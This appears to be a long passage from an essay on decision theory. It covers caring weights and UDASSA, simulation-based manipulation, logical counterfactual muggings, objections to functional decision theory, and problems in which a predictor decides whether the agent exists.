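The reply is even weaker for an updateless agent, whose weights don't change in response to evidence, because nothing you observe later can show that you picked the wrong machine. In the counterfactual mugging, you should pay unless the tails world has at least 100 times the weight of the heads world. If the coin is deterministic, the two worlds must differ in their laws or starting conditions, so one may take slightly longer to specify. If the heads world takes six more bits on your machine, the tails world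 has 64 times the weight and you should pay, but with seven more bits it has 128 times the weight and you should keep the $100.

UDASSA also gives no weight to worlds that no program can compute. Matolcsi recalls an old question of Dai's about an advanced alien civilisation that has always been honest and kind to us. The aliens say they have a halting oracle, a device that can determine whether any given program will ever stop. No ordinary computer can do this for every program, so a world containing such a device has a weight of zero. If the weights are probabilities, you have to be certain that the aliens are wrong, whatever they show you. If the weights measure care, you can believe them, but you have to be completely indifferent to what happens to everyone in their world, including the aliens and yourself.

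Finally, UDASSA gives a lot of influence to anyone who can run simulations. Finney accepts that making more copies of a moment increases its weight. Matolcsi argues that most people with experiences like ours are probably simulated. We seem to live in the millennium in which our species will either spread to many planets or die out, and biological minds in such a period use only a minute fraction of the energy in the universe. A civilisation that had spread across galaxies could use far more. Matolcsi thinks simulated people would vastly outnumber real ones even if there were only a one-in-a-billion chance that such a civilisation would spend a billionth of its resources on simulating people like us.

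Simulators could use this to manipulate you. Suppose some aliens want you to get wet. They run a huge number of copies of you standing at your front door, and arrange for lightning to strike every copy that takes an umbrella. Most of the weight on your present experience is then in simulations where taking an umbrella is fatal, so you leave yours at home, and so does the original you.

Matolcsi mostly acts as if he isn't in a simulation. On the caring view, he can justify this because his choice may affect whole galaxies if he is the original and humanity's future is at stake, but affects very little if he is in a short simulation. This is a good reason to ignore the simulators when making momentous decisions, but not necessarily when making minor ones, such as whether to take an umbrella.

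### Obelisks and printed worlds

Matolcsi gives two more cases where people exploit the formula. In the first, a civilisation builds a golden obelisk bigger than any other in the universe. "The planet with the biggest obelisk" is a short description, so everything that happens near the obelisk gets more weight. The builders hold a wonderful party around it, and by UDASSA's standards the universe has become much better. Other civilisations want their own parties to count for more, so they build bigger obelisks, until everyone spends most of their resources on obelisks.

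In the second case, people are unhappy with our universe because its usable energy will eventually run out. They design a better one with infinite time and resources, and add complete scans of their own brains to its program. Nobody in our universe could run this program to the end, and the brain scans make it so long that the world it describes has almost no weight. So they print the program and paste copies all over the galaxies. A short program can now compute our universe, find the most common text in it and run that text, which gives the ideal world enormously more weight.

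If the weights measured how real things are, the posters would have made a world more real, which is very hard to believe. Someone who thinks the weights measure how much they care can refuse to give that world more weight. Matolcsi's response to the obelisk is "Very clever, but I don't care." He expects the weights he finally settles on to include some rule against such tricks, even if he can't state it precisely. He also thinks every formally defined weighting will be open to such tricks, so avoiding them will always take some judgement.

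### Many weightings, each with a limit

In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi proposes an alternative called Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care. You begin with a collection of distributions that each spread weight differently over worlds and moments. You give each distribution a share of your care, and that share caps the value you can get from it.

One of his examples is a distribution that covers all of space and time in our universe, with later moments counting for 1% less per billion years. Suppose you give this distribution 2% of your care. If the whole universe were full of joy, it would be worth the full 2%. An act that raised the joyful fraction of the universe from 0.2% to 0.3% at every time would be worth 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002. If you learned that space contains a hundred times as many stars as you had thought, the distribution would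 still be worth at most 2%. To choose between acts, you add up their effects in all the distributions, including the effects of other people's decisions that are logically tied to yours.

Matolcsi calls the limits very important. Without them, a theory that suddenly predicted a trillion times more people could determine all your decisions. Under the limits, such a theory can still dominate a distribution that covers several theories, but it can't reduce the care you have set aside for a rival. The limits also block Pascal's wager, which recommends religion because even a small chance of an infinite reward is worth more than anything finite. Matolcsi estimates that about 1/10,000 of his influence on what he cares about depends on some existing religion being true, and the possibility of an infinite heaven can't raise that fraction.

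Limits also help with Boltzmann brains, brains that form by chance from drifting particles long after the stars have burned out. If the universe lasts forever, there may be infinitely more of them than of ordinary brains. But hardly any of them have orderly experiences, so a person with orderly experiences has almost no influence on distributions that mostly contain Boltzmann brains. Most of that person's influence is on distributions that favour ordinary people, so those are the ones they should act on.

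### From 0.1% to 99%

Matolcsi gives only about 0.1% of his care to distributions that favour mathematically simple worlds. The rest goes to what he calls mystical distributions. One of these favours the most dramatic worlds, and another favours the best. Another favours the worst worlds, because he would like the worst moments to be a little less bad.

He thinks starting with simplicity alone is cheating, because simplicity appeals to us only after we have seen how well physics works. He imagines a voice from a burning bush announcing that this is the most just and merciful of worlds, full of spirits and miracles, and explaining convincingly why it contains evil. He asks whether we would walk away because we had already decided to care only about simple worlds.

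Matolcsi argues that someone who cares mainly about drama should still behave almost normally. In the most dramatic worlds, he would expect to see things like dragons that defy gravity, but he sees a world that seems to follow a few simple laws. His choices here can affect the dramatic worlds only through some odd connection between those worlds and his own. For example, a god in a dramatic world might create people in simple-looking worlds and later bring out the ones it likes.

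Matolcsi gives that sort of connection a weight of 0.1%, the same weight he gives his own care for simplicity, and divides it by four because such stories are contrived. His influence on the mystical distributions is then 99.9% × 0.1% × 1/4, or about 0.025%, compared with 0.1% for the simple worlds. The mystical distributions therefore account for 0.025/0.125, or 20%, of his total influence, though two further considerations reduce this share.

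| What he takes into account | Share of the mystical distributions |
|---|---|
| how much he cares, before any observation | 99.9% of his care |
| the world looks orderly | 20% of his influence |
| he lives at a time that matters unusually for simple worlds, but perhaps not for the others | 10% |
| he has very little idea how to help the others | 1% |

The remaining 99% of his influence is on distributions for which a world like ours needs no special explanation. He admits that the numbers are "kind of made up". The 1% has some effect on his plans. Since he can't tell what a god in a dramatic world would want, the best he can do is become wiser and kinder, and he thinks he should perhaps call his grandparents slightly more often.

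When a commenter asked how he could update without probabilities, Matolcsi replied that he follows a single policy throughout. "Get a sword if you have seen a lot of dragons, and otherwise don't" is a good policy for someone who cares about both worlds with dragons and worlds without them. When he sees no dragons, he follows the second part of the policy and doesn't get a sword. Dai uses the same procedure for the urn.

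### Whether ordinary behaviour comes out or goes in

The calculation shows that you don't need a strong preference for simplicity to behave normally. If Matolcsi gave simple worlds a millionth of his care instead of a thousandth, the mystical share in the second row would still be 20%, because he would also give a millionth to the odd connections, and the two changes would cancel out.

But they cancel only because he uses the same number twice. Another commenter asked why the two should be related. Matolcsi answered that both depend on how strange it is to give special importance to simple physics. If he finds it strange, he should expect gods in dramatic worlds to find it strange too. This is a reasonable guess, but a god might easily have different tastes. If the weight of the odd connections were 1% instead of 0.1%, the mystical share would start at 71%, and the same further reductions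 would leave it at about 9%. With a weight of 10%, it would end up at about half. Ordinary behaviour would survive a weight of 1% fairly well, but not 10%.

A bigger assumption concerns the future. In his first post, Matolcsi considers a law of nature on which the sun rises every day until 1 June 2026 and never again. On 31 May, a world with this law looked exactly like a simple one. You could have been living in such a world, so if you had cared a great deal about these worlds, you would have needed no god to connect you to them, and nothing in the calculation reduces their share.

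A rule about the starting weights keeps their share low. Broad, natural distributions get a lot of weight and narrow, weird ones get little, and Matolcsi decides what counts as weird. His expectation that the sun will rise tomorrow is therefore built into the weights. So although the framework explains why someone who loves drama needn't buy a sword, it doesn't explain why anyone should expect tomorrow to resemble today. Nobody else has justified that expectation without assuming something similar.

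### What would make a set of weights mistaken

Matolcsi doesn't believe in objective morality, and he regards the weights as part of his morality. But he thinks his present weights could be wrong, because they are an estimate of the ones he would choose after what he calls a Long Reflection, a period of careful thought once the world is safer. Two people could still end up with different weights after careful reflection, and on his view neither would have a reason to think the other had made a mistake.

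He also worries that he can adjust the weights until he gets the answer he wants. One of his examples shows how this could happen. Scientists have two theories, A and B, that seem equally plausible. In both, there are a million worlds, each with a different value of some physical constant. According to A, all of them can support life, while according to B, only one can, though B doesn't specify which. You are alive, so how should you bet?

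On the self-indication assumption, A is a million times more likely than B, because it predicts a million times as many living worlds. Matolcsi finds this too extreme. Suppose he gives a weight of 0.5 to the combined distribution over both theories' living worlds, and 0.05 to each theory's separate distribution. Nearly all the living worlds in the combined distribution belong to A, so B gets little more than the 0.05 from its separate distribution, out of a total of 0.6, which is 8.3%. He says this sounds about right. Someone else might find it about right to give each separate distribution 0.2, which would raise B's share to 22%.

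The framework does rule out some answers. Matolcsi's general principle is that when you split a distribution in two, the parts together should get less weight than the whole. So if the two theories get equal weights, B's share must stay below 25%. He would like to find out whether other people who use the framework reach the same conclusions about new puzzles. Agreement would show that the framework is more than a way of recording his own reactions, though it might only reflect shared intuitions.

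A set of weights can also have consequences you can't accept. Suppose you want only to reduce suffering, and you give some weight to a distribution that averages over all living beings. A cruel civilisation in another branch has created a trillion miserable creatures. If we create a trillion happy people, average suffering falls by half, which you should count as an improvement even though we haven't helped any of the creatures. Matolcsi calls this the conclusion he is least comfortable with, and says you could reasonably avoid it by giving no weight to averages over living beings. He still gives them some weight, partly because they lead to better answers in cases like that of the two theories. He treats weights much as people treat moral principles, comparing the consequences of keeping one with those of the alternatives.

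### If every world is real, does anything you do matter?

Many people who accept caring weights also think that all possible worlds are equally real, and philosophers raised a disturbing argument against that view when Lewis defended it. Suppose you see a child drowning in a pond. If you pull her out, somebody very like you in another world will leave a similar child to drown. If you walk past, somebody in another world will save the child instead. One child lives and one dies either way, so you seem to have no reason to rescue her. Fischer (2017) cites a paper by Heller, subtitled "how I learned to stop worrying and let the children drown", in *The Moral Objection to Modal Realism*.

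Lewis (1986) discusses the objection in *On the Plurality of Worlds*, under the heading "A Road to Indifference?". His answer, which *What Would Lewis Do?* quotes, is that "an ethics of our own world is quite universalistic enough". He thinks it is probably too universalistic already, and a betrayal of our particular affections. If you think of morality in terms of loyalty and honour, or of rules and duties, evils in other worlds are irrelevant. You want to save this child and not be someone who let her drown, rather than to reduce the number of drownings across all possible worlds.

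*Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem* (2022) offers Lewis a second answer. As a two-boxer, he could treat the person in the other world like the predictor in Newcomb's problem. That person's choice may be correlated with yours, but you can't cause it. Whatever they do, one more child survives if you save yours, just as you get an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes.

This second answer won't appeal to someone who pays in the counterfactual mugging, since nearly everyone who pays Omega also takes one box. But UDT and FDT offer a different answer. The objection assumes that your choice makes somebody else do the opposite. Anyone who carries out the same procedure as you on the same input will do the same thing, so by deciding to save the child, you settle that all of them save theirs. People who walk past are following some other procedure, and you aren't responsible for them. An objector could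 reply that what your procedure will do is already a mathematical fact, so the total is fixed after all. To answer that, you have to make sense of supposing that your procedure does something it doesn't do.

Lewis's own answer is also difficult for someone who pays Omega. If evils in other worlds are irrelevant to you, $10,000 in another world should be irrelevant too. Ben, who pays because he thinks the heads branch is as real as his own, can't say on Monday that people in other worlds count as much as anyone here, and on Tuesday that only the child in front of him matters. (A quantum coin might be an exception. The branches share a past, so they are arguably parts of a single world in Lewis's sense, and an ethics of our own world could then cover both.)

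Ben could say instead that people in other worlds matter, but less. Suppose he cares *k* times as much about his own world as about any other. Saving the child is worth 1, and even if this somehow caused a drowning elsewhere, that would subtract only 1/*k*, so any *k* above 1 answers the objection. After hearing "tails", he values paying Omega at $10,000/*k* − $100, which is positive as long as *k* is below 100. If *k* is 10, he saves the child and also pays Omega, with an expected gain of $900 from paying by his own weights.

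So someone who pays can give a mild version of Lewis's answer. The drawback is that Ben now favours whichever world he finds himself in, and Dai's procedure can't represent that kind of indexical preference. If the prize were only $500, he would want to pay before the toss but refuse after hearing "tails", because $500/10 is less than $100.

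## Handling branches that are logically impossible

The heads branch describes a way things could have gone, even if Ben cares little about other worlds. But if Omega bases the game on a mathematical fact instead of a coin flip, one of the two branches contains a contradiction.

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009) replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of π. Omega tells you that it has calculated the digit to be 8 and asks you for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid in the even case.

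This logical counterfactual mugging is harder for Ben to handle than for Anna. A world where the digit is odd would be inconsistent, so even Tegmark's multiverse doesn't contain one, and Ben can't say that he is paying to benefit somebody who exists. Nesov nevertheless thinks the two muggings are essentially the same, and uses this one to argue against the intuition that a coin could land either way but a logical truth couldn't.

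### The effect on the sum

Before you work out the digit, you have no reason to favour odd or even, so you give each case a weight of one half. Paying is then worth $4,950, as it was with the coin. Once you have calculated the digit, you would normally give the odd case a weight of zero, and paying is worth −$100.

Suppose you leave the weight at one half, as UDT does with the coin. If your weights are probabilities, they now violate the rules of probability, because the axioms of arithmetic entail that the digit is even, and anyone certain of the axioms must be certain of that too. In the discussion under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), one commenter replied that 50% is a perfectly good probability for someone who hasn't done the calculation. That seems right, but it doesn't justify keeping the weight at one half after you have done it.

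The payoffs also become contradictory. If the digit, which is 8, is also 7, then 8 = 7, and subtracting 7 from both sides gives 1 = 0. Multiplying both sides by 10,000 makes the $10,000 prize equal to $0. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so in the odd branch you both get the money and don't get it.

Caring weights avoid the problem with probabilities, because nobody has shown that how much you care about a branch must obey the rules of probability. But they don't help with the payoffs, because caring about a branch can guide your choice only if you know what your choice would do there.

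### How Omega could make the prediction

Omega has a similar problem. The 10,001st digit of π is 5, so if Omega uses that digit, it has to decide whether you would have paid if the digit had been even. It can't find out by running your program normally, because you would calculate the digit and find that it is odd.

Nesov's Omega edits the program instead. Suppose your program calls a procedure to check whether the digit is even, and pays if the answer is yes. Omega replaces the procedure with the answer "yes" and runs the rest. The result is a different program that contains no contradiction, so whether it pays is an ordinary fact.

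A commenter objected that there is no objective answer to what you would do if 1 were even, so Omega's verdict would depend on the details of Omega's own code. Nesov admitted that this counterfactual would be much harder to construct than one about a remote digit. Your knowledge of the digit comes from one procedure, which Omega can replace, whereas the fact that 1 is odd affects nearly everything you do with numbers. Nesov still regarded the two cases as the same in kind.

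The surgery also gives you an ordinary reason to pay. If Omega may have tampered with your arithmetic, getting the answer "even" doesn't show that the digit is even. You could be the real person in the even case, or an altered model in the odd case. If you think these are equally likely, paying is worth $4,950 on average, and you haven't supposed anything impossible. A commenter who suggested this pointed out that you can still believe a logical truth could only be one way, as long as you don't know which way it is.

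This applies eva_'s doubt about being real to a calculator. Like that doubt, it gives you no reason to pay if Omega can reason about your program without running an altered copy.

### Care instead of existence

A commenter on *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) proposed using "care" rather than "existence" as the input to a decision theory. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) Under this proposal, you care about a hypothetical case if you would pay a penny today, unconditionally, to prevent your loved ones from dying in it.

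You would presumably pay a penny to protect your family if some distant, uncalculated digit of π is even, and another penny to protect them if that digit is odd. You care about both cases, even though you know that one of them is provably impossible. If you had limited time to make decisions, you wouldn't want a decision theory that ignored your concern for both.

The example shows that a usable decision theory can't begin by discarding everything impossible, because you often don't know what is impossible. But a simpler explanation for the pennies is that you are insuring against your own ignorance. Someone who cares only about what exists would buy the same insurance, since either case might be the one that exists. The other participant in the exchange thought both interpretations led to the same conclusions.

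A better test is to offer the insurance again after somebody has proved that the digit is even. I doubt that many people would pay another penny to save their families in the odd case. Paying Omega after you have done the calculation is justified only if you still care about the odd case after the proof, and having bought the insurance before the proof doesn't show that you do.

Garrabrant's Game of Life creatures don't show it either. B cares about them even though nobody runs their world, but the rule still determines what happens to them. A commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* makes the related objection that an agent should care about the structures that statements describe. On this view, a false mathematical statement doesn't describe a structure, so there is nothing for the agent to care about.

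### When caring should stop

The best argument for continuing to care comes from imagining an AI that can't calculate the digit. It has to write a successor program, which will have enough computing power to calculate the digit and will then face Omega. The AI gets whatever the successor wins.

Omega asks for money only if the digit is even, so the successor doesn't need to calculate the digit before deciding. The AI only has to specify whether the successor pays when asked. Specifying "pay" amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that gives each case a probability of one half will take this bet and write a successor that pays, even though the successor can see that the odd case is impossible.

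If the AI could instead turn itself into the more powerful program, it would want its preferences to stay the same. Benson-Tilsen describes the conflict in *Open problem*. An agent that doesn't know a fact has to care about worlds where that fact is false. If it stops caring about them when it learns the fact, its goals have changed, and the earlier agent has a reason to prevent that.

Dai (2012), in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, asks how much ignorance you should then pretend to have, using an example with two agents, one of which wants only paperclips and the other only staples. The millionth digit of π is odd, so Omega has given the universe to the paperclip maximiser, which can make 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have given it to the staple maximiser, which could have made 10^10 staples or 10^20 paperclips.

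Before they knew the digit, the paperclip maximiser and the staple maximiser would both have agreed to swap control, since that gives each a half chance of 10^20 of the objects it values instead of a half chance of 10^10. The staple maximiser now asks for the universe on these grounds. Dai asks whether, if the paperclip maximiser should agree, it should also honour deals it would have made if it hadn't known that 1 + 1 = 2.

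One commenter at first thought the paperclip maximiser should refuse. They argued that observing a coin tells you which branch you are in, and both branches still count, but calculating a digit tells you that the other branch "doesn't exist and has zero value". This is Anna's argument, and it is more persuasive here than for the coin. Dai then asked whether the commenter would also refuse to commit to the swap before knowing the digit. The commenter changed their mind more than once and ended up not knowing what the right decision was, and Dai was equally unsure.

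The successor argument suggests where an agent could stop caring about impossible branches. If you have known that 1 + 1 = 2 for as long as you have been choosing policies, you had no ignorant earlier self with a reason to bind you to act otherwise. Benson-Tilsen accepts that an agent can start with some mathematical facts built in, and nobody will be able to mug it using those facts. Facts it learns later are harder to handle, and Benson-Tilsen asks, "how can you meta-think without doing any actual thinking?" The agent's starting weights must leave these facts open, but must also contain enough mathematics for it to work out what its policies would lead to.

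An agent that keeps its original weights can still use what it calculates. Suppose that, besides the mugging, somebody offers you a straight bet of $100 at even odds on whether the digit is odd or even, and lets you choose your side.

| Policy | If the digit is odd | If the digit is even | Average at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on odd without calculating | +$100 | −$100 | $0 |
| Calculate, then bet on the right answer | +$100 | +$100 | $100 |
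| Pay Omega when asked, whatever you have calculated | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse Omega if you calculate that the digit is even | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The same weights favor doing the calculation for the straight bet and disregarding it in the mugging. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes an algorithm meant to behave this way. The algorithm chooses which program to run next, rather than which act to perform, so one of its options is a program that calculates the digit and bets accordingly.

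To assign weights to impossible cases, the algorithm uses theories such as "the axioms of arithmetic, plus the claim that the digit is odd". This theory is inconsistent, so it proves both that you get $10,000 and that you don't. But the algorithm samples proofs at random and is more likely to pick short ones. If the digit is hard to calculate, the proofs that use the contradiction are very long, so the algorithm rarely samples them.

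For example, suppose each extra symbol in a proof halves its weight. If the proof that you get the prize has 100 symbols and the shortest proof that you don't has 120, the first counts about a million times as much, so the odd case behaves almost like a consistent world.

Under such a rule, an agent cares less about an impossible branch as its contradiction becomes easier to find. A very short proof that the digit is even, for example, would make the odd case easy to refute. A commenter on the earlier post asked why an agent should lose out because the digit happens to have a short proof. Another answered that a mathematical fact may work like a coin flip only if it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. If the fact were as obvious as 1 = 1, even the agent's earlier self would have refused the bet.

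I find this the most plausible answer to when you should stop caring about an impossible branch, though it makes your decision depend on which proof system you use to measure proof length. It also implies that you should pay Omega even after seeing a proof, if the proof is long enough. Anyone who thinks knowing a fact is sufficient reason to act on it will still refuse to pay.

### Supposing that your own procedure is different

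FDT requires you to suppose something impossible even when Omega tosses an ordinary coin. Your decision procedure's output is as necessary as the fact that 6288 + 1048 equals 7336, so asking what would happen if the output were different involves a logical counterfactual.

Yudkowsky and Soares see the lack of a satisfactory account of reasoning about logically impossible branches as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, but call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), an earlier paper on the same approach, is less confident. It asks which laws of logic a logical counterfactual violates, and concedes that the question may not be meaningful.

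In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains why he recommended major revisions when he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. Mathematicians often suppose something false to refute it, and they accept whatever follows from the supposition. For example, they might suppose there is a largest prime, derive a contradiction and conclude that there isn't one.

If FDT agents reason that anything follows from a logical impossibility, then impossible two-boxing would lead to an empty box, but also to a box with a million dollars in it and to one containing a round square, so FDT could not recommend anything.

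Schwarz also argues that the agent's probabilities would be incoherent. While supposing that its procedure outputs "two-box", the agent presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that the procedure outputs "one-box". Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that their hypotheticals are only tools, not beliefs. But they also claim that a theorem by James Joyce, which derives expected utility maximisation from conditions on rational preference, applies to FDT. Schwarz points out that this theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

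His other worry is that supposing FDT gives a different output in Newcomb's problem may require supposing that its outputs in other problems differ too. If so, FDT may recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of choosing a different act in another.

Bentham's Bulldog made a similar objection in 2026. A predictor seldom runs exactly your algorithm. Suppose your algorithm outputs "one-box" and the predictor's is similar but not identical. Bentham's Bulldog sees no fact that could settle what the predictor's algorithm outputs in the impossible world where yours outputs "two-box", and concludes that FDT doesn't determine what to do in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation. You could ask how learning your output would change your expectations about the predictor's, but then you would be treating mere correlations as EDT does, including the one between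 smoking and the lesion.

Some logicians dispute the claim that anything follows from an impossibility. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, discuss two statements about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" sounds false, while "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" sounds true. On the standard account, both are true because their if-clause is impossible.

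Huang and Wen add worlds where the laws of logic can fail. The truth of each sentence in these worlds is stipulated separately, so one contradiction doesn't make everything true. They also add worlds that obey classical logic but are impossible in some other way, such as one where gold has atomic number 50. You can still reason normally about those worlds.

An impossible supposition needn't imply everything, but the logic doesn't determine what an FDT agent should take it to imply. In a world where truths are stipulated sentence by sentence, somebody has to stipulate whether box B is full. If you put the false output in a world that obeys classical logic, you have to give up some axiom of arithmetic, and the logic doesn't determine which one.

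### Whether causal theories have the same problem

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT also involves impossible suppositions. In their view, CDT requires you to imagine your physical action changing while the output of your decision function stays the same.

Schwarz denies this. When causal decision theorists consider what would happen if you took one box, they imagine your decision function outputting "one-box" too. The formulations by Lewis, Joyce and Brian Skyrms involve no impossible proposition, since you could have been someone who decides differently.

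The reply works better against a CDT agent that knows its own program and the exact state of the world. For that agent to act differently, something it knows would have to be false. But the agent could imagine a small violation of the laws of physics, which is physically impossible but not contradictory. Even if CDT needs some impossible suppositions, as Bentham's Bulldog points out, it doesn't need to know how changing one mathematical function would change another. So the comparison doesn't make FDT's task easier.

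### Deciding before you know the answer

A more promising defence is that an agent doesn't know its own output while it is deciding. Yudkowsky and Soares note that mathematicians reason comfortably about the claim that the twin prime conjecture is false, although either this claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent could likewise treat "I one-box" and "I two-box" as claims it hasn't yet proved or refuted.

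This explains how deliberation can start, but the ignorance has to last until the agent chooses. Suppose an agent is choosing between $5 and $10 and looks for proofs of what it would get in each case. If it proves that it will take the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" counts as true, because in classical logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So the agent prefers the $5 and takes it, which makes the original proof correct.

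Such a misleading conditional is called a spurious counterfactual. Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, implies that some agents can prove one and so take the $5. Favouring short proofs may prevent this, since the proof that taking the $10 gets you $10 doesn't have to simulate the whole agent.

Ignorance doesn't help in the logical counterfactual mugging, because you already know the digit. You may not know whether you will pay, so you can consider both options. But you would receive the $10,000 only in a case you have already ruled out.

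### Taylor's two alternatives

Taylor (2020), in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, proposes doing without impossible worlds. Suppose a robot learns that its source code is a program called A. It believes it can take action X or Y, and takes X. Later it simulates A and finds that A outputs X. If it still thinks it could have taken Y, it seems to need a world where A outputs Y, but there is no such world.

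On one alternative view, which Taylor calls counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. While the robot was deciding, it didn't know what it would do, so it could use statements such as "if I take Y, I will get $10". Once it knows that it took X, all such statements about Y are trivially true and no longer useful.

This view has several drawbacks. You can't easily say that another agent made a mistake, because you may know things about its program that it didn't know when it chose. Spurious counterfactuals can also mislead the agent. The decision theory that best fits this view has the agent update on its observations, so it recommends different choices before and after the toss in the ordinary counterfactual mugging.

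Taylor preferred the other alternative, policy-dependent source code. On this view, if the robot had taken Y, its programmers would have written some other program, B, and the robot would have seen B when it looked at its source code. A different choice therefore implies a different past. The robot made a mistake when it held its source code fixed and asked what else it could have done. Schwarz makes a similar suggestion when he asks why FDT agents don't simply suppose that they are the kind of agent who chooses differently.

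This view avoids contradiction, but a world where you have a different program may differ from yours in other ways. Suppose a robot has learned from long experience that the left path pays $10 and the right path $5. A commenter asked what sort of world would contain a robot that had the same experience and still went right. It might be a strange world where the right path pays $100. If the real robot reasoned from that world, it would go right for a reward it can't get. Taylor answered that it is even stranger to imagine a perfect optimiser choosing the worse path, but acknowledged a resemblance to the smoking lesion problem. Like EDT, the approach treats the kind of agent you are as if it depended on your choice.

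Policy-dependent source code fits well with UDT, and it can justify paying Omega when the coin is physical. It doesn't help when Omega uses a digit of π instead, because the digit would be 8 whatever program you had. In the comments, Taylor said the agent should ignore evidence from its observations but make full use of logical facts. Such an agent would presumably refuse to pay once it had calculated the digit.

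### What doesn't depend on existence

Some of the trouble in these cases comes from asking what exists. If a hypothetical is like a note on scratch paper, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, you can write down "suppose the digit is odd" without believing in a world where it is odd. Clara can then draw the odd branch as easily as she drew the heads branch, even if Tegmark's multiverse doesn't contain it.

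She runs into difficulty when she fills in the payoffs. For the coin, she could rely on Omega's rules and ordinary physics, but for the digit she also has to decide which other mathematical facts to change and which to keep. Pragmatic FDT avoids asking whether two algorithms are the same, but it has no rule for this either.

A commenter under Nesov's post asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. If you multiply 10 by 3 and 3 by 3 and add the results, you get 38. But if you add 13 + 13 + 13, you never use 3 × 3 and you get 39. The answer therefore depends on how you calculate it, whether or not you believe in a world where 3 × 3 is 8.

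## Checking the method where your choice decides whether you exist

In the muggings, a coin or a digit determines how much money you have, but you exist either way. In other problems, a predictor decides whether you exist or survive. These problems are a harder test for any method that requires you to set aside what you know.

### A creator who makes only one-boxers

In *You're in Newcomb's Box*, HonoreDB (2011) imagines that Omega shows you two boxes with $100 in each. You can take both or only box B, and your choice has no other consequences. But first Omega tells you that you were created by a god called Prometheus. He had a large set of blueprints for human embryos and created only those he expected to grow into people who would take just box B in this situation. His predictions were very good, though not perfect.

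If you update on the fact that you exist, you should take both boxes, because taking box A won't make you vanish and will only show that Prometheus made a mistake. A commenter pointed out that two-boxers get $200 and exist, while one-boxers get $100 and exist. A defender of one-boxing answered that a two-boxer doesn't stop existing but will never have existed, which "might be better or worse than dying, but certainly sounds bad".

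If you don't update, you have to compare policies. Suppose Prometheus is right 99% of the time. Let *V* be the dollar value you place on existing, apart from the money in the boxes, where a world without you counts as zero. One-boxing is worth 0.99 × (*V* + 100), and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × (*V* + 200), so one-boxing is better whenever *V* is above about −$99. Even if *V* is zero, one-boxing is worth $99 and two-boxing only $2, because you have to exist to collect any money.

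Prometheus might guess by simulating the adult that each embryo would become. You could then be the simulation, in which case your choice would determine whether he creates the real person. If you think you are equally likely to be either, then under CDT you weigh two possible effects of one-boxing: you lose $100 if you are the real person, and she gains her life and $100 if you are the simulation. One-boxing is better if *V* is positive, but only if the simulation cares about the real person's life. One commenter did care, and would have taken one box. Another took no satisfaction in the thought of being created in another world, and didn't mind having their simulation turned off.

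Treating 0.99 and 0.01 as caring weights leaves the sum unchanged and doesn't help you find *V*, because you can't infer from a world's weight whether the world is better for having you in it. One commenter suggested that if there are many worlds, one-boxing means existing in more of them. Another replied that they didn't care about existing less frequently.

### Evolution and parents

HonoreDB is mainly interested in evolution and calls it Azathoth, after a mindless god in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. You exist because your ancestors had children. So if you take one box for Prometheus, you should apparently also try to have as many descendants as possible, even if that sometimes means cheating, rape or murder. HonoreDB doesn't accept this conclusion and asks readers to refute the argument.

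Several commenters answered that evolution isn't a predictor, because it produces the descendants of whoever reproduced and contains no model of you. HonoreDB replied that a process can work like a predictor without being one. For example, Omega could find the past player who most resembles you and fill the box if that player took only one box.

Another commenter worked through this suggestion with your parents as the past players. Even if you have a 95% chance of choosing as they did, you already know they chose to reproduce, because you are here. Your choice can't change that, so you can do as you like. But someone who reasoned this way would also take both boxes when they are transparent and full, so FDT needs a different reply.

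One commenter pointed out that the argument from evolution has the same structure as the smoking lesion problem. Genes that incline people to have few children are like the lesion. They affect both what you do and whether you were likely to be born, but your decision doesn't affect which genes you carry. The randomised trial that distinguishes a simulator from a gene reader gives the same result. If half the volunteers hear a lecture against having children, they may have fewer, but their great-grandparents will have had as many children as everyone else's. Prometheus, by contrast, would have foreseen the lecture and its effect on his embryos.

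FDT would treat your ancestors differently if they had used your procedure to answer the same question. A commenter imagines a planet where conditions stay the same for an enormous number of generations, and no generation can leave a message for the next. Someone there who thought of HonoreDB's argument could be fairly sure their ancestors had too. On Earth, hardly anyone had heard of the argument before 2011. Another commenter thinks UDT gives ordinary advice about having children, because people's decisions probably aren't connected closely enough.

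Schwarz describes a case in which the connection is stronger. You are deciding whether to have a child, knowing that it would make you miserable. Your father faced the same choice and followed FDT, as you do, and you would rather exist in misery than not exist. Suppose never existing is worth 0 to you, a miserable life 2 and a happy life 10. Having the child is then worth 2. Not having it is worth 10 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that your father wouldn't have had you if FDT advised against having children. FDT therefore recommends having the child if *p* is above 0.8, which makes every generation of a family that follows it miserable.

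Schwarz objects that CDT agents have much better lives in this situation. Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, calls the comparison unfair, because the father follows FDT in both cases and the CDT agent benefits from that. In Heighn's version, everybody follows the same theory as their father, so the people who follow FDT exist and those who follow CDT don't. This is a fair reply about who ends up existing, but it counts in favour of FDT only if a family line of miserable people is better than no family line.

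### Whether being created does you any good

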